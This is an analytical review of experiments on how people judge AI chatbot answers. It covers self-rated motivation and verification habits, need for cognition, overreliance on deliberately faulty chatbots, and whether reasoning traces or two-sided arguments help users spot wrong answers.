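The standard errors are all about .08. For the 12 statements together, motivation's separate slope is hard to distinguish from zero under any of the three assumptions, while verification's is about three standard errors from zero. The result is less clear for the statements without usable evidence, where motivation's slope is 2.2 standard errors from zero if the subscales correlate at .4, 1.9 if at .5, and 1.5 if at .6.

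The lower assumptions are more plausible. The correlations of .48 and .62 from the earlier studies are between factors, which exclude measurement error. Plain subscale averages would correlate somewhat less, at perhaps .43 to .55. Comparing the slopes for the total score and the subscales in Study 6 also suggests that the subscales correlated at about .42 on average. So motivation may well have a modest link of its own with accuracy when no evidence is available. It probably has little or none when a relevant source is available, because its correlation with accuracy there is close to zero even before verification is taken into account.

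Measurement error makes such estimates less certain. If the questionnaire measures verification imperfectly, holding the score constant does not hold the actual habit constant, and some of the habit's effect can be wrongly attributed to motivation. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses simulations to show how often this leads to false claims that one trait adds predictive value beyond another. In some conditions with large samples and moderately reliable measures, the error rate approached 100%. The problem looks smaller here. If the reliability of both subscales is about .90, as Cronbach's alpha suggests, correcting for it lowers the estimate for all statements from .06 to .05 and leaves the estimate for statements without evidence at .15. With the lower one-week stability figures from Study 5, the first estimate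 falls to about zero, while the second remains above .15.

The estimate could also understate the effect of motivation. Participants filled in the questionnaire after judging the statements, so someone who had just opened eight links may have rated herself as more of a checker. That would inflate verification's correlation with accuracy and leave less for motivation to explain. More fundamentally, wanting to understand AI might make people check more, as Lau and colleagues propose. Holding verification constant would then remove part of motivation's real effect. This objection would be stronger if motivation had more clearly predicted checking during the task. A slope of 0.18 on a five-step scale is compatible with a small effect of this kind, but not a large one.

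### Why motivated participants scored higher

Lau and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of active checking. They conclude that people who verify AI output and try to understand how models behave are better at telling true claims from false ones. In their view, the scale is best at identifying people who fill gaps in the evidence. When the link was useless, high scorers looked for confirmation elsewhere, even though they had been told this was unnecessary.

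In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), searching online for more information was among the most common ways of checking chatbot answers, along with reviewing the chatbot's own sources. Searching elsewhere would also explain why the advantage was largest when the links were useless. This explanation is reasonable for verification, because people with high verification scores reported checking more and using more methods.

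It fits motivation much less well. If motivated participants had been running web searches as well as opening links, they should have reported more methods, and they did not. But the count gives one point to someone who only opened links and one to someone who only searched the web, so motivated participants could have swapped one method for the other without changing it. Lau and colleagues asked which methods people used, so their data could show whether this happened, but the published results give only the number of methods.

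Prior knowledge is a simpler explanation. The statements resemble pub-quiz questions, on topics such as Everest, the Library of Alexandria, honey in Egyptian tombs and the invention of the World Wide Web. People who are curious about AI may be curious about many things, and so know more of the answers. Such knowledge would help most when participants had nothing to look up, and it would require no extra checking. The results for motivation fit both predictions. When asked how they had verified the statements, ten participants wrote in answers such as "my own memory", which the researchers did not count as verification.

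Lau and colleagues did not measure what participants already knew, which they list as a limitation. In their supplementary material, they also acknowledge that high scorers might do well without evidence by drawing on "well-calibrated knowledge", but they give this possibility little attention in the main text. Knowledge would not have helped with every item, because some supposedly true statements were loosely worded. One describes the Stockton and Darlington Railway as the first public railway, although horse-drawn public railways had opened in England earlier. Another describes the invention of the Web as laying the foundation for the modern Internet, although the Web runs on the Internet. A well-informed participant could reasonably have marked either one "Incorrect" and lost points. Such wording probably weakened the link between knowledge and accuracy, but most of the statements do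 not have this problem.

Motivated participants may also have been more willing to commit to an answer. Replacing an "Unsure" with a guess adds half a correct answer on average, because half of the guesses are right. On the six statements without usable evidence, one extra point of motivation was associated with 0.4 more correct answers. Guessing instead of answering "Unsure" on 0.8 more of those statements would produce the whole gain without any better judgment. This is plausible because, in the earlier studies, people with high motivation scores tended to be outgoing and cheerful, and such people may be less inclined to answer "Unsure".

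The results for statements with a relevant source weakly suggest the same. Each extra point of motivation was associated with 1.88 percentage points fewer "Unsure" answers. Replacing those answers with guesses would have raised accuracy by 0.94 percentage points, close to the observed rise of 0.89. For verification, guessing would have raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, but it rose by 4.69. So people with high verification scores seem to have used the sources, whereas those with high motivation scores may just have guessed more. However, the slopes for "Unsure" answers are not reliable, and neither is motivation's slope for accuracy with a relevant source, so the close match for motivation may be a coincidence.

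Lau and colleagues write that high scorers were less likely to answer "Unsure" when evidence was missing. They base this on the percentage of correct answers, which does not distinguish "Unsure" from wrong answers and so cannot show which of the two became rarer. They also do not report how often people answered "Unsure" to the statements without evidence, which is needed to test whether motivated people guessed more.

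Motivation's links with accuracy could also be due to chance. The supplementary material has 32 regressions, which test the total score and three subscales against eight outcomes each. Even if none of these predictors were related to any outcome, one or two of the 32 would be expected to fall below p = .05. Lau and colleagues did not adjust for this. A common correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of .0016. Motivation's link with overall accuracy (p = .010) does not meet that threshold, or the looser one of .006 for the eight motivation tests alone. Its link with accuracy on statements without evidence meets both, since a t-value of 3.55 corresponds to a p-value of about .0005. The correction is too strict here, because many of the outcomes overlap. But the researchers had also described their analysis of evidence use as exploratory, and had planned it for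 the total score and the verification subscale, not for motivation.

The result for statements without evidence most needs explaining, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Prior knowledge and willingness to answer explain it at least as well as outside searching does. Both may have contributed, since people who know a subject have good reason to commit to an answer. If either is the main cause, the finding reflects knowledge of trivia or confidence and has little to do with careful use of AI.

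### What the task leaves out

The task may understate how much motivation to understand language models helps people judge their output. Knowing how the models work is most useful when it helps people predict where they fail. Someone who knows that models invent references might treat a dead link as a warning sign, but in this task a dead link was equally likely to accompany a true or a false statement. Each participant saw one true and one false statement with a broken link, one of each with no link, and one of each with an irrelevant link. The researchers had good reason to balance the statements this way, since it kept the links from giving away the answers. Outside the laboratory, however, invented sources probably accompany invented claims more often than true ones, and a person who understood this could benefit from it.

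Participants also could not request an explanation, rephrase a prompt or repeat a question to see if the answer changed, although two of the four motivation items are about efforts of this kind. The statements were unrelated to anything participants needed to know, and someone who does not check a claim about sharks might still check one about her rent.

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide alone before seeing the AI's advice, but this one did not. Its accuracy scores therefore partly reflect what participants already knew, and cannot be used to tell whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind.

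### What a decisive analysis would need

Lau and colleagues could resolve some of the uncertainty with their existing data. They could enter motivation and verification into one model, preferably a structural equation model, which Westfall and Yarkoni recommend and which estimates measurement error along with the slopes. They could also count "Unsure" separately from wrong answers and report results for true and false statements separately. If motivated participants accepted more true statements and more false ones, they were probably more willing to commit to an answer. If they accepted more true statements and fewer false ones, they were better at telling them apart, whether through knowledge or checking.

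Separating the effect of prior knowledge from the effect of checking would require a new study. Participants could judge the same claims before seeing the chatbot's output, or researchers could use claims so obscure that almost nobody knows the answers. Logs of link clicks and web searches could replace participants' recollections. Participants should also fill in the questionnaire on an earlier day, so that their behaviour in the task cannot affect how they describe themselves.

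The study should also test participants' AI literacy, as Lau and colleagues recommend. Self-ratings would be a poor substitute. When Verí pooled three studies that compared self-rated with tested AI literacy, the average correlation was .055, and the range of plausible values included zero. All three studies came from one research programme, so the correlation may differ elsewhere, but these results don't justify using one measure in place of the other.

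The new study would also have to be larger. Lau and colleagues planned theirs to detect a correlation of .22 between the scale and accuracy. If the subscales correlate at .5, the new study would need about 420 people for the usual 80% chance of detecting a separate slope of .15 for motivation, and about 2,600 for a separate slope of .06.

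## Enjoyment of effortful thinking and resistance to wrong AI answers

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is broader than motivation to understand AI, but researchers have tested more directly whether it protects people from wrong AI answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had people solve reasoning problems with an optional chatbot that secretly gave right answers to some problems and wrong answers to others. Three experiments and a small online replication covered 1,372 people and 9,593 problem attempts. Because the wrong answers were assigned at random, the experiments can show how they affect people's accuracy. The evidence on need for cognition is weaker because that trait was not randomly assigned.

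### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that Lau and colleagues also used in a short form. In a made-up problem of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much is the pen? Many people want to say 20 cents, but then the notebook would cost $2.20 and the pair $2.40. If the pen costs p, then p + (p + 2) = 2.20, so p is 10 cents.

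The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, ran inside the survey page. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it, and typed in their own answers.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was accurate, 25 points more than the group without AI, and 31.5% when it was faulty, 14 points less (15 in the abstract). People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%) than people without it (65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

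Participants opened the chat on only a little over half of the problems. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, assumes that a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy only when people opened it. The 14.3-point drop in accuracy then comes entirely from the 52.8% of cases in which they did, so the drop in those cases was 14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points. So for every 80 wrong answers people took from the chatbot, they would have solved about 27 of those problems correctly without it and gotten about 53 wrong anyway.

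Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep control of the reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of using a calculator for arithmetic.

However, the experiments did not measure how carefully people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave infer surrender whenever someone opens the chat, receives a wrong answer and submits it. Across the studies, people submitted 73.2% of the wrong answers they received this way. In 19.7% of cases, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong. So a participant who thought hard, made the usual mistake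 and then saw the chatbot agree is counted as surrendering, while one who ignored the chatbot and did all the work herself is counted as offloading. Overreliance is a safer name for what the researchers measured, because it doesn't imply anything about what people were thinking.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot for every problem but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. In Study 3, 450 people did the same task without a timer. About half received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had solved it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Its last two columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice.

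| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Time pressure made people worse at the problems with or without AI. It did not reliably change how selectively they followed the chatbot, and they followed about three-quarters of its wrong answers whether or not they were under time pressure.

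Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. Among people who opened the chat, those given rewards and feedback relied on it more appropriately. They rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. But rewards and feedback also made people much better at solving problems alone, so the harm from a faulty chatbot did not shrink. Among everyone with access to a faulty chatbot, accuracy was 12 points below unaided accuracy in the control group (30.7% against 42.4%) and 19 points below it in the rewarded group (45.5% against 64.2%). The increase from 12 to 19 could be chance, but these results don't suggest that motivation fully protected people from wrong answers.

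Study 3 cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an experiment that varied money but not feedback. The 812 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, which the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When AI was available, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.93 questions, compared with 5.44 among people with no money at stake, and their accuracy was 17%, compared with 10%. People without AI were more accurate, at 28% without money at stake and 33% with it.

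Marcoccia and colleagues also let participants decline to answer, an outcome Shaw and Nave did not measure. When no money was at stake, people without AI declined 17% of the time and people with access to it declined 1% of the time. With money at stake, the figures were 21% and 2%. The harm from wrong advice therefore includes cases where people would otherwise have admitted they did not know.

### Need for cognition, trust and intelligence

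After the problems, participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments completed a five-item need for cognition questionnaire and a three-item questionnaire on trust in AI. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The odds ratios in the table show how the odds of an outcome multiply when a trait is one standard deviation higher. They come from regression coefficients, such as the 0.62 for need for cognition and accuracy with a faulty chatbot, which gives e^0.62 = 1.86. If someone with average need for cognition has a 31.5% chance of solving a problem despite a faulty chatbot, someone one standard deviation above average has a 46% chance.

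| Outcome | Need for cognition: odds ratio (p) | Trust in AI: odds ratio (p) | Fluid intelligence: odds ratio (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: solving the problem when the chatbot is faulty | 1.86 (.002) | 0.36 (below .001) | 1.96 (below .001) |
| Study 1: opening the chat | 0.65 (.019) | 1.64 (.007) | 0.70 (.062) |
| Study 1: following a faulty answer after opening the chat | 0.74 (.410) | 3.47 (below .001) | 0.23 (below .001) |
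| Study 2: following the chatbot after opening the chat | 0.84 (.161) | 2.51 (below .001) | 1.09 (.478) |
| All studies: accuracy gap between right and faulty chatbot | 0.83 (.032) | 2.81 (below .001) | 0.69 (below .001) |
| All studies: following a faulty answer instead of correctly rejecting it | 0.46 (below .001) | 4.36 (below .001) | 0.37 (below .001) |

Trust in AI is the strongest and most consistent predictor. The results for need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, are mixed. In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition did better when the chatbot was faulty, but this seems to be partly because they opened it less often. After seeing a wrong answer, they were not reliably more likely to reject it. Study 2 also found no reliable link between need for cognition and following the chatbot.

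Evidence that people with a higher need for cognition used the chatbot less in Study 2 is also weak. A regression showed only a trend (p = .101). Shaw and Nave also found that people who opened the chat at least twice had a lower need for cognition than everyone else (3.36 against 3.57), with a very small p-value. But that test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom for 485 participants, so they must have counted each person several times. Counting each person once would probably leave a difference of a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence.

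Wharton Executive Education says analytically inclined people are more likely to notice a faulty answer and push back. The last row of the table supports this and draws on more data than the separate studies. However, it compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the problem, and people who are good at such problems are more likely to be in the second group. Need for cognition may be associated with skill at puzzles as well as with scrutiny of AI.

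Avoiding the chatbot also means giving up a gain in accuracy. In Study 1, access to it raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%, even though it was wrong about half the time. Never opening it may only suit people who can solve most of the problems alone.

Shaw and Nave do not say whether need for cognition still mattered once they controlled for intelligence. Their figures allow a rough answer, using the same method as for motivation and verification in Lau and colleagues' data. No two traits in Study 1 correlated above .18, so that is the most that need for cognition and intelligence can have overlapped there. The coefficients for following a faulty answer are −0.78 for need for cognition and −0.99 for intelligence (the natural logarithms of 0.46 and 0.37). Need for cognition's separate coefficient would then be about

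(−0.78 + 0.18 × 0.99) ÷ (1 − 0.18²) = −0.62

This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.54, so intelligence would explain only a small part of the link. The link with the accuracy gap is less robust, because its odds ratio would move from 0.83 to about 0.88, only 1.4 standard errors from no effect. Both estimates treat logistic coefficients like linear regression slopes and assume that the correlation in Study 1 holds for the other studies. Measurement error is also a problem, since a two-minute test measures intelligence only roughly.

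### Enjoying thought without curiosity about AI

These results are indirect evidence about motivation to understand AI, because the experiments did not measure whether people wondered how the chatbot produced its answers. Participants could reject a wrong answer without knowing anything about language models. Someone who works out that the pen costs 10 cents can see that "20 cents" is wrong, whether it came from a chatbot or a friend.

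The traits overlap too little to fill this gap. Need for cognition correlated at .36 with the total score on Lau and colleagues' scale, so the two share 13% of their variation. Assuming that need for cognition also correlates at .36 with the motivation subscale, and at .20 with resisting wrong answers, motivation would correlate with resistance at .36 × .20 = .07 if it mattered only through this overlap. Few studies could detect a correlation that small.

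The two traits may have opposite effects on how many AI answers people see. In Study 1, people high in need for cognition opened the chatbot less, whereas in Lau and colleagues' data, people motivated to understand AI used it more often. People who enjoy solving problems may leave the chatbot closed so they can work out the answer themselves, while people curious about AI might open it just to see what it does.

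### Making people think before they see advice

If people who like thinking are better protected against wrong AI answers, designers might protect others by making them think. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice. Participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

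The researchers also found that cognitive forcing helped people high in need for cognition more, probably because a delay gives people an opportunity to think but does not make them take it. The design may therefore do least for the people who most need help. The finding also suggests that need for cognition matters more when people have an opportunity to think, which could partly explain why its effects vary between experiments.

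### Advisers that are always wrong or sometimes silent

In two experimental projects from late 2026, researchers measured need for cognition and had everyone answer before seeing any advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that need for cognition mattered a little. In the first three experiments, students answered two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and for some students it was always the wrong one.

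In the third experiment, the last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued against the right answer. The model had already been wrong four times, yet 48% of students who received no feedback gave in to it, compared with 21% of those who learned the right answer after each conversation. This shows that feedback can have a large effect without payment, so it may account for much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third study. Their chatbot was wrong only about half the time, though, so feedback gave people a less clear reason to distrust it.

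Across the three experiments, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition lowered the chance of being persuaded by 3.9 percentage points (p = .005). Two students who were two standard deviations apart would differ by about 8 points, compared with the 27-point effect of feedback. Jones and colleagues tested need for cognition as one of ten subscales in an exploratory analysis. After they corrected for the number of tests, its link with changing one's answer narrowly missed significance (p = .054), but its link with changes in confidence remained significant (p = .009).

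The analysis combined true and false advice and adjusted only for the average difference between them, so it does not show whether people high in need for cognition resisted false advice in particular. If they resisted true advice just as much, some of their resistance was underreliance. Jones and colleagues suggest that low scorers were less willing to work through the model's fluent, dense arguments. That is plausible, but the same unwillingness could make someone ignore a good argument. They also found no reliable link between resistance and students' ratings of their own expertise, though those ratings predicted how many questions students got right at the start.

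Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI adviser that sometimes withholds its advice. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions with advice the researchers had prepared using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured need for cognition with three statements but did not report whether it had an effect, so Jones and colleagues' finding still lacks a second test. All of the advice was sound, so any link with need for cognition could only have shown whether people who enjoy thinking accept or reject good advice.

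The results do show that confidence in one's own judgment can lead to underreliance. When the AI advised on every decision, people who considered themselves financially skilled took its advice 38.2% of the time in the last two decisions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. When the AI had withheld advice twice earlier, the self-rated skilled group took its advice more often (53.3%) and the others slightly less often (68.1%). The self-rated skilled group also reported less mental effort dealing with the AI when it sometimes withheld advice. People who enjoy effort might mind constant advice less, and Wolczynski and colleagues could test this with their existing data.

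## Showing users the model's reasoning

People who want to know how a chatbot reached an answer can often read some of its reasoning trace, the intermediate text the model wrote before answering. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the trace, while some open models, such as DeepSeek R1, show all of it. If reading traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, those motivated to understand AI could benefit from reading them.

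Researchers have run experiments on showing users a model's reasoning, but they did not measure the users' motivation to understand AI. The results can therefore show how explanations affect people on average, but not whether curious people benefit more from them.

### Exam answers that participants could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the most direct test in *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly selective Indian engineering entrance exam. One problem asks for the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, so the main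 results measure behaviour rather than self-report.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which differed in what accompanied the problem:

- the answer only
- the answer and the full trace that DeepSeek R1 had written
- the answer and a short summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer and an argument that it was correct, written by another model, DeepSeek V3
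- the answer and DeepSeek V3's arguments both for and against it

Palod and colleagues chose such hard problems because easy ones would reveal little about which explanations help. A participant who can solve a problem can compare the AI's answer with her own and ignore the explanation. Participants also needed enough schooling to follow the explanations, because someone who has never studied integrals would find all of them equally confusing. The researchers made half of the answers wrong because, with a nearly perfect model, people who accept every answer are nearly always right, whichever explanation they read.

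An explanation can help by making an answer easier to check, but the experiment's design mostly prevents this. The tenant from the earlier example is better placed to check an answer, since she can look up any statute the trace names.

### Which answers people accepted

The main measure is false trust, the share of the answers a person judged correct that were wrong. Someone who judges ten answers correct, four of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 40%.

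| Shown with the problem | Answers judged correct (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3 | 47.3 |
| Full trace | 64.5 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 40.9 |

False trust can fall because people accept fewer wrong answers or because they accept more right ones. To separate the two, one needs the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Half of the answers were right, so the overall acceptance rate is the average of the rates for right and wrong answers. It follows that

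wrong answers accepted = 2 × overall acceptance − right answers accepted

The paper's second set of results includes recall, the share of right answers accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and accuracy is the share of all judgments that were correct. For the full trace, the calculation gives 2 × 64.5 − 76.0 = 53.0%. The table below adds these derived shares to the published figures.

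| Shown with the problem | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted, derived (%) | Wrong answers accepted, as published (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3 | 60.9 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Full trace | 57.9 | 76.0 | 60.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4 | 64.6 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 56.2 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
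| Arguments for and against | 59.1 | 67.7 | 60.4 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

The derived and published shares differ by up to 1.4 points, apparently because the paper's tables count slightly different numbers of people.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument fits that description better because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers much more.

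Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their table, false trust was highest with the answer alone. They attribute that high false trust to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. Participants in the other conditions had the same limits, so if this explanation is correct, the traces helped.

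A narrower criticism of traces remains, because people who read them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The traces seem to have reduced underreliance but not overreliance, which is the problem that worries most researchers in this field. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) is more critical in its summary of earlier research on traces with highlighted passages, reporting that highlighting can help users recognise right answers but can also make wrong ones persuasive.

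Like the total of appropriate decisions, false trust depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people who read traces accept 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, but the model is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept 675 right and 54 wrong. False trust would be 54 ÷ 729 = 7%, compared with 42% in the experiment, even though their judgment would be no better.

### Arguments for and against

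Two-sided explanations worked best when the AI's answer was wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* had already reported in 2024 that showing people why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced overreliance in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. Palod and colleagues compare the method with peer review, in which an editor weighs a reviewer's points for and against a paper.

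People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right. So the arguments against an answer did not simply make people wary. However, compared with showing only the argument for an answer, adding the argument against it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and of right answers by 6, so a good part of its effect was general caution.

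The opposing case could also be weak. DeepSeek R1's answer to the integral was right, and DeepSeek V3 listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, without identifying an actual one. A reader who cannot do the calculation cannot tell whether such a warning applies.

Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. In their published figures, the summary also did both, though by small margins. The full trace matched the two-sided arguments in accuracy, so which of those two is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong legal notice period is much worse for the tenant than distrusting a right one, she should prefer the two-sided arguments.

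### How reliable the differences are

The significance tests compare every other condition with the two-sided arguments, and two of the comparisons of people's judgments were significant. People who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging it correctly (odds ratio 0.72, p = .032), and people who saw the one-sided argument had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.73, p = .017). People who saw traces did not differ reliably from those who saw the two-sided arguments in accuracy or in how often they accepted right or wrong answers.

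Even the two significant results are fragile. They come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and problems. This would normally widen the intervals, but here they were narrower than in the paper's plain comparison of percentages. In the plain comparison, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The interval for the comparison with the one-sided argument also includes zero.

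None of the tests compares traces with the answer alone, although the paper's central claim about traces depends on that comparison. The published percentages allow a rough version:

| | Full trace | Answer only | Difference | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75 of 100 | 58 of 96 | 14.6 points | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54 of 100 | 52 of 96 | −0.2 points | 0.0 |

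The gain on right answers is probably real. The result for wrong answers has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction, so traces could have made overreliance considerably worse or better without the experiment detecting it. It is also unclear whether traces improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two differences, 14.8 points, is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. These calculations treat all judgments as independent, so they probably understate the uncertainty. An experiment with about 85 people per condition would have had the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

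The researchers gave all participants the same four problems and drew the other four at random. Separate results for the shared problems would show whether one group received easier material, but the paper reports only pooled results.

It does break the results down by how well people thought they could solve each problem, which they said before seeing the AI's answer. The table gives accuracy, with false trust in brackets.

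| Shown with the problem | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 (29.2) | 47.4 (51.0) | 46.7 (54.3) |
| Full trace | 63.6 (33.3) | 61.7 (41.3) | 58.9 (43.9) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 (21.4) | 51.8 (44.9) | 57.0 (48.1) |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9 (33.3) | 61.0 (37.3) | 51.2 (53.6) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 (28.6) | 64.0 (35.7) | 56.7 (45.9) |

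The last column matters most because the researchers designed the experiment around people who cannot solve the problem. For them, the full trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust of the five conditions. The one-sided argument hardly helped them, which is the paper's best evidence that an explanation can persuade without informing. People who said they knew the answer did best without an explanation, but there were few of them. An accuracy of 61.5%, for example, could come from only 13 judgments, 8 of them correct.

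Taken together, these results are weak evidence that traces help people who cannot check an answer, and weaker evidence that they mislead them.

### Agreement, tone and layout

Participants in the exam study judged answers, so it is unclear how closely they read the traces. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) directly asked 800 online workers whether a model's reasoning contained an error. Each worker saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a chain of reasoning based on text from GPT-4V. Some chains had no errors. The researchers edited the others to skip a necessary step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. After answering the error question, participants rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. The error question is a small test of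 performance, while agreement and trust are self-reports.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error (%) | Agreement, 1 to 7 | Trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement and trust correlated at .82. Park and colleagues infer that people trust a system mainly because they like its verdict, whatever the quality of its reasoning. That may be partly true. The tenant is likely to be less critical of a trace that ends in the sixty days she hoped for. But people rated agreement and trust one after the other for the same output, which by itself would make the ratings similar, and the correlation cannot show which came first. Contradictions and invented details also lowered average trust by about a point, so participants did respond to bad reasoning.

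Failing to notice the flaws seems to be the bigger problem. People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12, almost the same as people who saw reasoning without errors, while those who spotted one rated it at 1.99. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to spot. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning chains that six models wrote for similar scenarios. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem obvious.

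A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, though agreement and trust barely changed. People reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the text used phrases such as "it is evident that", compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. These percentages seem to include reasoning chains without errors, because they are too low to be averages for the flawed chains alone. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest when a step was missing. In Chaiken's terms, a confident tone is a cue that can lead people to stop checking early.

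The layout of the reasoning also matters. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, including plain numbered steps, a plan that is then carried out, and smaller subproblems. The problems were easier than the engineering exam and included school arithmetic and logic puzzles. The researchers planted a single error in some of the traces and asked participants to find it.

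| Format | Chose it as their favourite (%) | Located the planted error (%) | False alarm on a correct trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22.0 | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| Plan, then solution | 26.0 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| Subproblems | 22.0 | 90.5 | 20.8 |

People's preference for a format was therefore a poor guide to how well they could check it. Lim and colleagues also warn that the more structured formats caused more false alarms, but this rests on very few people, since the rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would match 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26. The difference in locating errors between plain steps and the plan format is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

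The 95.5% also shows that people can use a trace well when they can check its steps. But finding a planted error is easier than deciding whether to accept an answer, because participants know from the question to look for an error. The tenant may only skim the trace unless she has a reason to suspect a mistake.

### Faithfulness

A reasoning trace that helps someone judge an answer may still misrepresent where the answer came from. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer, while validity is whether the steps support the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant "sixty days" because that figure is common in its training text, and then cites a city ordinance that does require sixty days. The explanation is valid and the tenant can use it, but it is not faithful.

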